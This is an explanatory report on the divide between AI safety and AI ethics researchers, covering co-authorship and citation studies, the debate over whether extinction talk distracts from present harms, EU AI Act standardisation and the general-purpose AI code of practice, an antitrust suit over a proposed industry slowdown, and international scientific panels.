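Researchers in AI safety and in AI ethics, the wider field around fair machine learning, can work for years without responding to each other because they don't have to answer to a shared body. By contrast, when California considered robotaxis, the companies, the fire department and disabled passengers all had to make their case to the same commission. Two teams have tried to measure how often safety and ethics researchers work separately, one by looking at who writes papers together and the other by looking at what the papers discuss.

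### Who writes papers with whom

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias", and used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers. They classed a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if it matched only one list, and as mixed if it matched both. They then labelled each author based on that author's papers.

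Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-author links were between people in the same field. The separate figures, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, are both lower, which would be consistent if each link between the fields counts against both. Out of every 100 links, about 47 would then join two safety authors, 36 would join two ethics authors and 17 would join one of each, giving 47 out of 64 for safety and 36 out of 53 for ethics. If the same authors had chosen co-authors at random, about half of the links would have been between the fields.

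The labels probably exaggerate the separation. Just over half (51%) of these authors are mixed. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have written a paper together, because that paper would make at least one of them mixed. Every link between the two sides therefore involves a mixed author, whom the calculation apparently assigned to one side, and a different dividing line would give a different percentage. Co-authors' labels also tend to match because they are based partly on the papers they share. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels, but shuffling removes this similarity, so the comparison can't correct for it.

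The keywords are also a problem because "explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list. A paper about explaining loan refusals to applicants could therefore be labelled as either safety or ethics, depending on the wording of its abstract. The language model removed many irrelevant papers, but the keywords still determined the labels of the rest.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers. (The abstract refers to 5% of papers, but the results rank authors.) The figure was still 86.4% when the field labels were shuffled, so nearly all of this concentration would appear in any network with the same few prolific authors, however they were divided into fields.

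Another of their results makes the gap look smaller. Chains of up to five co-author links connect 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics author, compared with the 21.5% they would expect if the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random. But such chains connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers. The study is good evidence that people mostly write papers with colleagues in their own field, but much weaker evidence that the two fields would lose contact without a few people linking them.

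### Whether papers discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers. AI safety had no comparable conferences, so they took the safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, and included work that had not been peer reviewed.

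A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how seriously the paper deals with the other field's positions, or with the tension between the fields. Integration is how far it brings both fields' concerns into one framework. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, which gives four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
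|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Some researchers coexist with the other field, discussing both safety and ethics concerns but avoiding the points where they conflict. Others try to bridge the fields by addressing those conflicts and looking for problems to work on together. A third group confronts the other field and rejects its framing, for instance by arguing that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational.

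Disengagement accounted for 95.4% of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe this mode as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't show that anyone refused. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mention the other field, and many have no reason to. Someone who measures bias in a loan model may be very worried about extinction but see no need to discuss it in that paper. The 95.4% figure measures silence, which could reflect agreement, disagreement or a lack of space.

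The scoring is also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed in the three rare modes. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and got 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. These figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where the reasons persuaded them, so the higher figures are not independent evidence that the model was right.

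They checked only 100 of the papers that the model had classified as disengaged. Even if all 100 were correct, up to about 3% of the others, or roughly 100 papers, could be misclassified. Adding them to the 163 in the rare modes would raise the engaged share from 4.6% to about 7.5%. The finding that most papers ignore the other field would still hold, but the exact split between coexistence, bridging and confrontation is uncertain.

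Many of the disengaged papers, which don't address the other field, still deal with the same problems. Researchers in both fields study why models are hard to explain, whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, and what happens when real data differ from training data. When researchers do address the other field, they often discuss human values. About a third of the bridging and confrontational papers discuss moral reasoning in AI systems, compared with a tenth of the disengaged ones. Researchers who bridge the fields might use a safety technique for learning preferences to ask whose preferences a system should follow, while those who confront the other field doubt that contested values can be combined into one target.

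Technical work on reliability is almost absent from these exchanges. A fifth of the disengaged papers deal with robustness (whether a system keeps working under attack or in unusual conditions), but none of the 59 bridging papers do. This gap matters because safeguards can interfere with one another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier work in which methods for reducing toxic language biased a model against marginalised groups, a problem that testing only for toxicity would miss.

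### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

Safety and ethics researchers disagree mainly about attention and money. Many ethics researchers think that talk of extinction draws both away from people whom AI is already harming. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and responds to it. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) noted that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from their existing products. Lazar and Nelson thought that technical work alone could not limit either present or future dangers, though they did not want less safety research.

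Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the distraction argument into steps. In one version, which works only if every step is true, talk of extinction creates hype, the hype attracts investment, and the investment draws effort away from present harms. They suggest a simpler explanation for the first step, which is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and then made people worry about where AI was heading. They take more seriously the possibility that technology executives distract from current harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves. But executives could do that without mentioning extinction, so the argument still needs evidence that talk of extinction gave them their influence.

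Safety researchers make the opposite complaint, that a field devoted to present harm neglects much larger dangers. If AI had even a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected loss would be 80 million lives, and extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake. One reply is that the 1% has no firm basis. In the experiment by Karger and colleagues, estimates of extinction risk fell nearly a millionfold when the form of the question changed, whereas an auditor can count the people whom a biased system has refused. Roytburg and Miller describe another complaint, made from an engineering point of view, that developers often can't tell from calls for justice or inclusion what to change in a model. This is true of some ethics research, but a programmer can directly implement the fairness criteria in the COMPAS dispute.

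Some writers deny that concern about present harms competes with concern about existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social harms of existing systems could make other catastrophes more likely or harder to manage. If so, reducing those harms also reduces existential risk. The paper describes possible mechanisms but leaves estimates of their likelihood to later work, so it can't show how much of a safety budget should go to present harms. On the safety side, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that concern about one danger generally reinforces concern about others.

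Others object to both priorities. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a UK House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and wanted policymakers to focus on nearer-term threats, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. The article argues that the usual list of immediate harms does not adequately describe AI's possible effects in poorer countries either. It cites Kenya, where misinformation campaigns were causing damage before large language models arrived.

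### Experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one part of the dispute in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely those effects were, or how serious they would be.

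Reading about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or job losses, and in the first experiment that concern rose slightly. Participants in every group thought present harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third experiment, with more participants, found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so one stray result of this size is unsurprising.

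The experiments are fairly strong evidence that worrying about one AI danger does not make a person worry less about another, at least right after reading a few headlines. They provide little evidence about institutions. A person can worry more about every danger at once, but a foundation cannot give the same money to two projects, and a minister has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. Answering them would require tracking budgets and official agendas over several years and estimating what they would have contained otherwise.

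### A workshop and a research agenda

In November 2023 a workshop at Stanford University brought safety researchers together with people who study fairness, accountability and transparency. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) reports that Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT used a standard safety result at the workshop to argue for inclusion.

Suppose a designer cares about ten things but can measure only eight, and tells an AI system to maximise those eight. Under fairly mild assumptions, the system will eventually sacrifice the other two to gain a little more of the eight. Safety researchers use this result to explain how a slightly incomplete goal can end in disaster. Hadfield-Menell replaced the ten things with ten people. If the designer ignores what two of them care about, those two end up worse off than before, rather than just missing the benefits. Audience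 members pointed out that the proof assumes the things people care about are independent. If all ten people breathe the same air, for example, a system that keeps it clean for eight of them also protects the other two.

At the workshop, researchers from Google DeepMind also described how they had used focus groups from marginalised communities in the United States to write rules for a language model. Some in the audience asked whether a private company should be running the exercise, and whether advocacy groups should have been there. Shalaleh Rismani of the Mila institute in Montreal proposed borrowing a method from safety engineering, in which analysts list the losses they want to prevent and then look for the control failures that could cause them. This method suits physical machines, but is harder to apply to a chatbot that people can use for almost anything. The report records many open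 questions and a general wish to involve more people, but no joint commitments.

Related conversations led to *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025), which presents 15 proposals for research on governing AI, understanding AI systems and improving their effects on society. One is to develop shared tests. For example, people worried about misinformation and people worried that a model could escape human control by persuading people could both use the same measurements of a model's power to persuade. Another is to investigate AI accidents as engineers investigate crashes, looking at organisations and users as well as software.

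The agenda came mostly from discussions at a 2023 workshop held by Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety laboratory. Curtis and colleagues left out proposals that had little support, that nobody was available to write about, or that involved no new research, such as creating public institutions. They acknowledge that their backgrounds centre on safety and risk, and that the agenda needs people who know more about social justice, legal theory and international governance. The agenda is best understood as a list of ways safety researchers could use ideas from ethics, and it does not show that the two communities agreed on what to study first.

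### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The most ambitious attempt at a shared institution is IASEAI, whose Paris conferences are open to both fields. According to the CDAC Network, one of its affiliates, IASEAI grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A steering committee under the AI researcher Stuart Russell began work in May 2024, and the association became a non-profit that November. The Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) reports that the first conference ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and companies. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the second conference, in 2026, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*.

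Ethics organisations, including Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, have joined the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), but some of its money comes from the safety side. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, lists a $1.95 million grant to the association for general support in *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026). Roytburg and Miller welcome the association but note that its own call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They would like joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both fields.

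Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 experts, many recruited through the 2026 conference, and interviewed 17. Interviewees valued meetings of this kind, but one said that safety groups "have money and presence", and another said that the attempts to connect the fields "didn't quite work this year". The two fields as a whole may view joint events less favourably, since people who dislike them were less likely to be on the attendee list.

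The survey suggests that the experts disagree more about which kinds of evidence to value than about how serious the dangers are. Technical, social and governance researchers gave similar severity ratings to four scenarios, including biased decisions, the erosion of human skills and human extinction. But technical researchers placed less value on research with human participants, relative to methods such as automated tests, than social researchers did. Technical researchers also collaborated least with other disciplines.

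Cost is one reason researchers work apart. One interviewee said a computational paper cost less than $1,000, while another had to abandon a study of how people work with AI that would have cost about $300,000. Researchers also worry about how colleagues and supervisors will judge their work. One theoretical researcher avoided human studies for fear that colleagues would dismiss them as women's work, and a doctoral student planned to include social questions in a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research to a sceptical supervisor. Conferences alone are unlikely to change what supervisors and funders reward.

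### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

Stix and Maas recommend incompletely theorised agreements, which could also let safety and ethics researchers cooperate without first settling their disagreement. In their summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)*, they argue that it is urgent to resolve or bypass unnecessary divisions among people working on AI policy.

Independent testing of AI models is a good candidate for joint work. A safety researcher may want outsiders to test a model because it might help someone make a weapon, and an ethics researcher because it might reject qualified job applicants. Critics who put present harm first demanded mandatory testing and transparency, with evaluators independent of the industry, in a statement on the Bletchley summit (AI Now Institute, *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*). Many safety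 researchers want the same rules. People from both fields already work on policy together in a group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its members include Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Solon Barocas and Sorelle Friedler, who helped found research on fair machine learning (Institute for Advanced Study, *AI Policy and Governance Working Group*).

Stix and Maas accept that the agreement they propose may be a stopgap with vague wording. People can agree on a policy while setting aside their different reasons for supporting it, but those differences matter again as soon as somebody has to apply it. If a law requires testing before release and a regulator can afford ten tests, the law's supporters will disagree about how many should look for dangerous abilities and how many for discrimination, and about whether a bad result should block the release.

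Sometimes the reasons lead to opposite policies, leaving nothing to agree on. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, lets anyone run and modify it. Someone worried about misuse may want to keep a powerful model's weights private because nobody can recall them after release, while someone worried about concentrated power may want them public so that a few companies do not control who can use AI and on what terms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found this conflict in the papers they studied, and think that technical research could reduce it. Releasing only some parts of a model, or releasing it in stages, might help a little, but would not settle how much central control is justified.

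### Why some researchers prefer to stay apart

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour joint work on shared problems, but they don't recommend merging the fields. Groups with separate methods and funding can follow different lines of inquiry, and a mistake common in one may be obvious to the other. Safety and ethics researchers who had to agree before publishing might drop the questions that divide them, which are often the ones most worth studying. But if the groups stay apart, each may rediscover what the other already knows.

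A merger could also leave ethics researchers with little say, and make ethics a small part of safety, if safety organisations pay for the meetings and supply most of the speakers. Some experts Bo and colleagues interviewed worried that a few institutions would become gatekeepers if they tried to unify the field from above. Bo and colleagues themselves warn of "human-washing", in which technical researchers add a few human participants to a study to make it look better grounded. Journals or conferences would encourage this if they made human studies compulsory without training people to do them well.

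Open conflict is sometimes useful too. When critics of the 2023 letter objected to how it cited their work, they made readers ask who was speaking for the field and which harms the letter had left out. A joint drafting committee might have produced a text both sides could sign, but it would probably have settled those questions in private.

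## Negotiating common rules in standards committees and the EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, leaves much of the detail for others to write, so people who disagree about AI risk have to work on the same documents. A committee is drafting technical standards, which set out agreed requirements or methods, for AI systems in sensitive areas such as hiring. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The two procedures treat objections very differently.

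### How a standards committee reaches consensus

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) formally define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests" (reproduced in Electropedia's *consensus*, 2013). The committee must also have tried to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus need not mean unanimity, according to a note to the definition.

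Under this definition, an expert does not prevent consensus by objecting once and letting the matter drop, or by repeatedly objecting to a trivial point. A single company that opposes a central requirement to the end might not prevent it either, but opposition from all the consumer organisations probably would. The definition does not specify which interests are important, so the people running the committee have to decide.

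ISO/IEC (2026) set out the stages in the first procedures common to both organisations. Someone proposes a standard, experts taking part as individuals draft it, and the committee discusses the draft. National standards bodies then comment and vote at the enquiry stage, and a further approval stage may follow before publication. Under ISO's usual rule, a draft passes if at least two thirds of the participating national bodies that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count. If only participating bodies vote, the draft therefore needs at least three quarters of the votes in favour. The table shows the possible results when 24 participating bodies vote.

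| Votes for | Votes against | Unanimity | Simple majority | ISO rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 18 | 6 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 17 | 7 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| 13 | 11 | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The vote measures agreement among countries, whereas the definition of consensus refers to interests. If an important interest, such as consumer groups, keeps opposing a draft in all 24 countries but the other members of each national committee outvote it, the result is still 24 to 0. National bodies are supposed to prevent this. An earlier edition of the procedures, reproduced by Metanorma, makes them responsible for considering all the interests in their country before they take a position, and ISO's guidance is that the position should reflect a balance of those interests. Other countries see only the final position, so they can't easily tell whether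 it reflects that balance.

A national body that thinks a committee decided wrongly can appeal to a higher level of the organisation. A charity or a rejected job applicant would first have to persuade a national body to take up the complaint.

### The committee for the AI Act

Since 1985, EU product laws have typically stated essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. The European Commission described how this works for AI in its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, which set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. When a standard is ready, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume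 that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law it covers. Companies can comply in other ways, but they then have to demonstrate compliance themselves, so many will probably treat the standards as mandatory.

National standards bodies appoint most of JTC 21's experts. Four European organisations also have a right to take part, on behalf of consumers (ANEC), workers (the European Trade Union Confederation, or ETUC), the environment (ECOS) and small businesses (SBS). Other active groups include 5Rights, which works on children's rights, and Equinet, a network of public equality bodies.

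The share of members from industry is disputed. In *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members and concluded that 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. The Commission cites a questionnaire launched by the committee's inclusiveness group in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of respondents. The two counts may differ because they classify self-employed consultants differently, or because some members did not answer the questionnaire. Outsiders can't check, because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not the expert's employer, and the Commission says it has no official figures.

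Even an accurate count would be a poor measure of influence. SBS, which represents small businesses, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management. The ETUC leads the inclusiveness group. ANEC has experts in every working group, while ECOS mostly follows the work from a distance.

### What civil society can do

In the working groups, experts from the four organisations have the same rights as other experts. They can propose text and argue for it, which may matter more than a vote because much of the content is settled before voting begins. They can also comment on finished drafts and submit a formal opinion, favourable or unfavourable, which national bodies see during the vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a presentation with slides by the ETUC, the opinion does not affect the result. The ETUC calls the right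 to submit one "nice to have" but says it has limited force, and rarely uses it.

The unions would need someone in each of the 34 national bodies to influence the vote itself, and they do not have enough experts. The ETUC has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff and about 14 to 17 experts for all its work on standards, which also covers wind turbines and hairdressers' gloves. It calls the system "pay to play". Unlike a union, a company can recover the cost of years of meetings, because it needs the standard to sell its products.

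EU grants offset part of this disadvantage. The Commission gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year and the ETUC €366,000 for work on standards of every kind. It acknowledges that these organisations still find it hard to contribute because the process is long and expensive. Civil society therefore has an opportunity to persuade the committee, but little power to stop it.

### Why the standards ran late

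The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. When its officials reviewed all the drafts that February, they found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of individual standards and how the standards fitted together.

The committee could not simply adopt existing international standards. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, as a way to meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system, because the two documents use different concepts of risk. The international standard, which experts had spent years agreeing on, mainly addresses risks to an organisation's own objectives, while the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights.

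In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then give final comments on each one. If the national bodies supported a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual second vote and leave the enquiry comments for the next version.

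Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. Their concern fits the formal definition of consensus, which requires a committee to try to reconcile conflicting arguments. A committee that postpones comments until after publication has not tried to do so for the version companies will use first. However, the enquiry still let every national body vote no. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the working group on quality management still agreed on its draft unanimously on 14 October, and that the committee's chair drew up a plan to address the experts' concerns.

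That draft became EN 18286, the first standard written to support the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. It sets out how a company should organise its work to meet the law's requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one part of a larger set. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, shows that the standards on risk management, human oversight, bias, datasets and cybersecurity were still drafts in July. The first standard the committee finished is the one most concerned with company procedures, rather than with how an AI system must behave.

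The Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems so that "standards, specifications and guidelines" would be in place first, its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Slow agreement in a private committee thus helped delay legal protection for the people these systems assess.

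### Whether engineers should settle questions of rights

A standard on bias in hiring software has to address which groups to compare, which errors to count and how large a difference is acceptable. The proofs that followed the COMPAS dispute show that mathematics cannot determine which criteria to use. The European Ombudsman, who opened the inquiry in September 2025 after a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, similarly wrote in the opening letter that CEN and CENELEC would have to make discretionary choices about the appropriate level of safety and protection of rights, as well as technical choices. *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, from the EESC, the committee that represents employers, workers and civil society in the EU, says that standards must not regulate workers' rights or working conditions.

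The Commission replies that elected lawmakers have already made the important decisions and that the committee only translates the Act into technical terms. It says this requires people who know how AI systems work, many of whom are in industry. The Commission reviews the result, the European Parliament and national governments can formally object to it, and anyone can comment on a draft during the enquiry. The Commission also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its expert groups to the committee, because those rules would exclude the companies that build AI.

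This answer works well for a standard on logging, where the law's purpose is clear and engineers know best how to record what a system did, but it is much weaker for bias. The Commission can reject a standard that contradicts the Act, but the Act sets no limit on how much more often a hiring system may reject qualified women than qualified men. The Commission therefore has nothing to check the committee's choice against, and it says it has no power to interfere with technical content that meets the law's objectives. Under its own checklist, standards should also leave no room for arbitrary choices. The committee must either decide a question of rights by setting a limit or leave each company to choose its own.

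In *European Ombudsman's How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability (2026)*, the decision that closed the case on 25 November, the Ombudsman found no maladministration. She was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards and is working to increase civil society's part in writing them, but she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. Publishing experts' employers and the minutes of meetings would let outsiders see who made the decisions about rights and what the alternatives were, although the same people would still make those decisions.

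### Nearly 1,000 participants and 13 chairs

The Act's rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, long before any standard for them could be ready. The law therefore provided for a code of practice, which the Commission's AI Office organised. Until standards exist, developers can use the code to show that they comply, although signing it does not give them the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard does.

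The first meeting took place online on 30 September 2024, with nearly 1,000 participants from AI companies, industry associations, universities and civil society. They joined four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the others with identifying systemic risks (large-scale dangers from the most capable models), reducing them by technical means, and managing them within a company. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs ran the groups and wrote the text. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the main open letters about extinction, chaired the group on technical measures. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance.

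The chairs published drafts of the code in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and collected comments after each. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, about two months late. The chairs decided which comments to accept, and participants never voted on the code. The Commission and the member states then judged whether it was adequate. A standards committee has to ask whether an important group still opposes its text, but the chairs could finish the code no matter which group objected.

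Participants did not have equal access to the chairs either. Developers of general-purpose models met the chairs in separate workshops, which Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl criticised as privileged access. The organisers had a practical reason for these workshops, since a voluntary code achieves little if the developers refuse to sign it. But being able to refuse also gave the developers leverage that the charities and academics lacked.

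### How discrimination moved down the list

Safety researchers and rights advocates were negotiating over the same list of systemic risks, and discrimination lost its place on it.

| Version | Systemic risks it names for all signatories | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | One of the six named risks |
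| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks; the same four kinds of weapon; loss of control; harmful manipulation | On a second list of risks for possible consideration |
| Final code, July 2025 | The same four risks as in the third draft | An example within the broad category of fundamental rights |

Under the final code, every company that signs the safety chapter and has a model with systemic risk must assess the four named risks. It must also follow a set process to look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A company therefore can't ignore discrimination completely, but it makes the first judgement about whether discrimination by its model counts as a systemic risk, a choice it doesn't have for biological weapons.

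The case for the shorter list rests on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Discrimination is not specific to those capabilities, as the dispute over the much simpler COMPAS tool showed. The Act also has separate rules for AI in hiring, education and law enforcement, where the harm from discrimination is most obvious.

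The same law also supports the case against it. The definition mentions effects on fundamental rights, and an introductory passage of the Act includes harmful bias and discrimination among the systemic risks. A very capable model can also spread bias in a way that COMPAS could not. If thousands of employers buy hiring tools built on one model, they may all reject an applicant whom the model underrates, whereas a biased manager affects only one employer's decisions.

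Both readings of the definition are reasonable, but later events strengthened the case for the second. The argument that other parts of the Act deal with discrimination depended on those parts applying soon. The rules for hiring systems now start in December 2027, and JTC 21 was still drafting its standard on bias in July 2026. Europe's ordinary anti-discrimination laws cover AI in the meantime, but a rejected applicant has to know that a model was involved to sue over it.

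### Who objected and who signed

After the third draft, several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act wrote to the Commission. They objected that the voluntary code made assessing risks to rights and democracy optional, and so narrowed a law that elected representatives had agreed. Civil society groups made the same complaint. The objectors wanted a longer list of risks, without dropping those that worry safety researchers, so the dispute was about how much work developers should have to do as well as which dangers matter.

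Many developers thought even the shorter list was too much. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's AI company, then called xAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security, and described the copyright provisions as overreach. The list of signatories that the Commission published on 1 August 2025 had 26 other names, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral AI. No major Chinese developer was among them. Organisations of writers, musicians and publishers protested that the copyright chapter did too little to protect their work.

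Like the White House accord, the code commits its signatories to a common procedure without requiring them to agree on how likely the risks are.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, and in November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Rights advocates gained a more formal role in advising on the Act that month, when its Advisory Forum elected one co-chair from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe to represent non-commercial views and another from an AI company to represent commercial ones.

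### When agreement between developers may be illegal

The code's negotiators worked under a law and a public authority. Developers who make their own agreements also have to consider competition law, which limits agreements between rivals. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for AI companies to cooperate on slowing development for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class.

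The plaintiffs argue that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly harm their customers, much as do rivals who agree to raise prices. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several laboratories called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but they object to the companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint".

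The plaintiffs will have to prove there was an agreement. US antitrust law does not forbid competitors from holding the same opinion or stating it publicly on the same day. It also generally protects people who ask the government for regulation, even if the regulation would reduce competition, so the July statement may not help them much.

Good intentions may not be enough to defend an agreement once it has been proved in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court did not accept that competition itself was dangerous.

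Standards committees have to follow competition law too. In the early 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of an influential American safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic, and the proposal to allow it lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the code's influence on legislation did not protect the leading steel company from an antitrust claim. The court contrasted this with standard-setting based on the merits of expert judgement, under procedures that stop interested members from biasing the result. The rules about balance and sustained opposition that slow JTC 21 therefore also help make it lawful for competitors to write standards together.

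Amodei had foreseen the problem, and his essay suggested that the government might mediate, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption or new legislation. An agreement on how to test models would probably be easier to defend in court than one on how fast to improve them. The plaintiffs' alternative is for each company to slow down alone, but the employees who signed the July statement had warned that companies face "intense competitive pressure" not to.

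## International scientific panels on AI risk

The members of a scientific panel read the research on a subject and write down what they can agree it shows, so that governments can argue about policy without also having to argue about the facts. Their job is narrower than that of the negotiators of the EU code of practice, who had to decide what developers must do. There are now two such international panels for AI, and Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. The usual model for this work is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988.

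### How the climate panel agrees on a text

An IPCC report begins with an outline that governments approve. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses from the nominees. The authors assess published studies and do no new research for the report. Outside experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and the authors must respond to every comment. The 2021 report on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors, who cited more than 14,000 studies and received about 78,000 comments.

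Governments then go through the summary for policymakers line by line until none of them objects to the wording. The authors attend and can refuse changes that the underlying chapters don't support. Governments accept the much longer chapters as a whole. A government that still disagrees can ask the panel to record its view.

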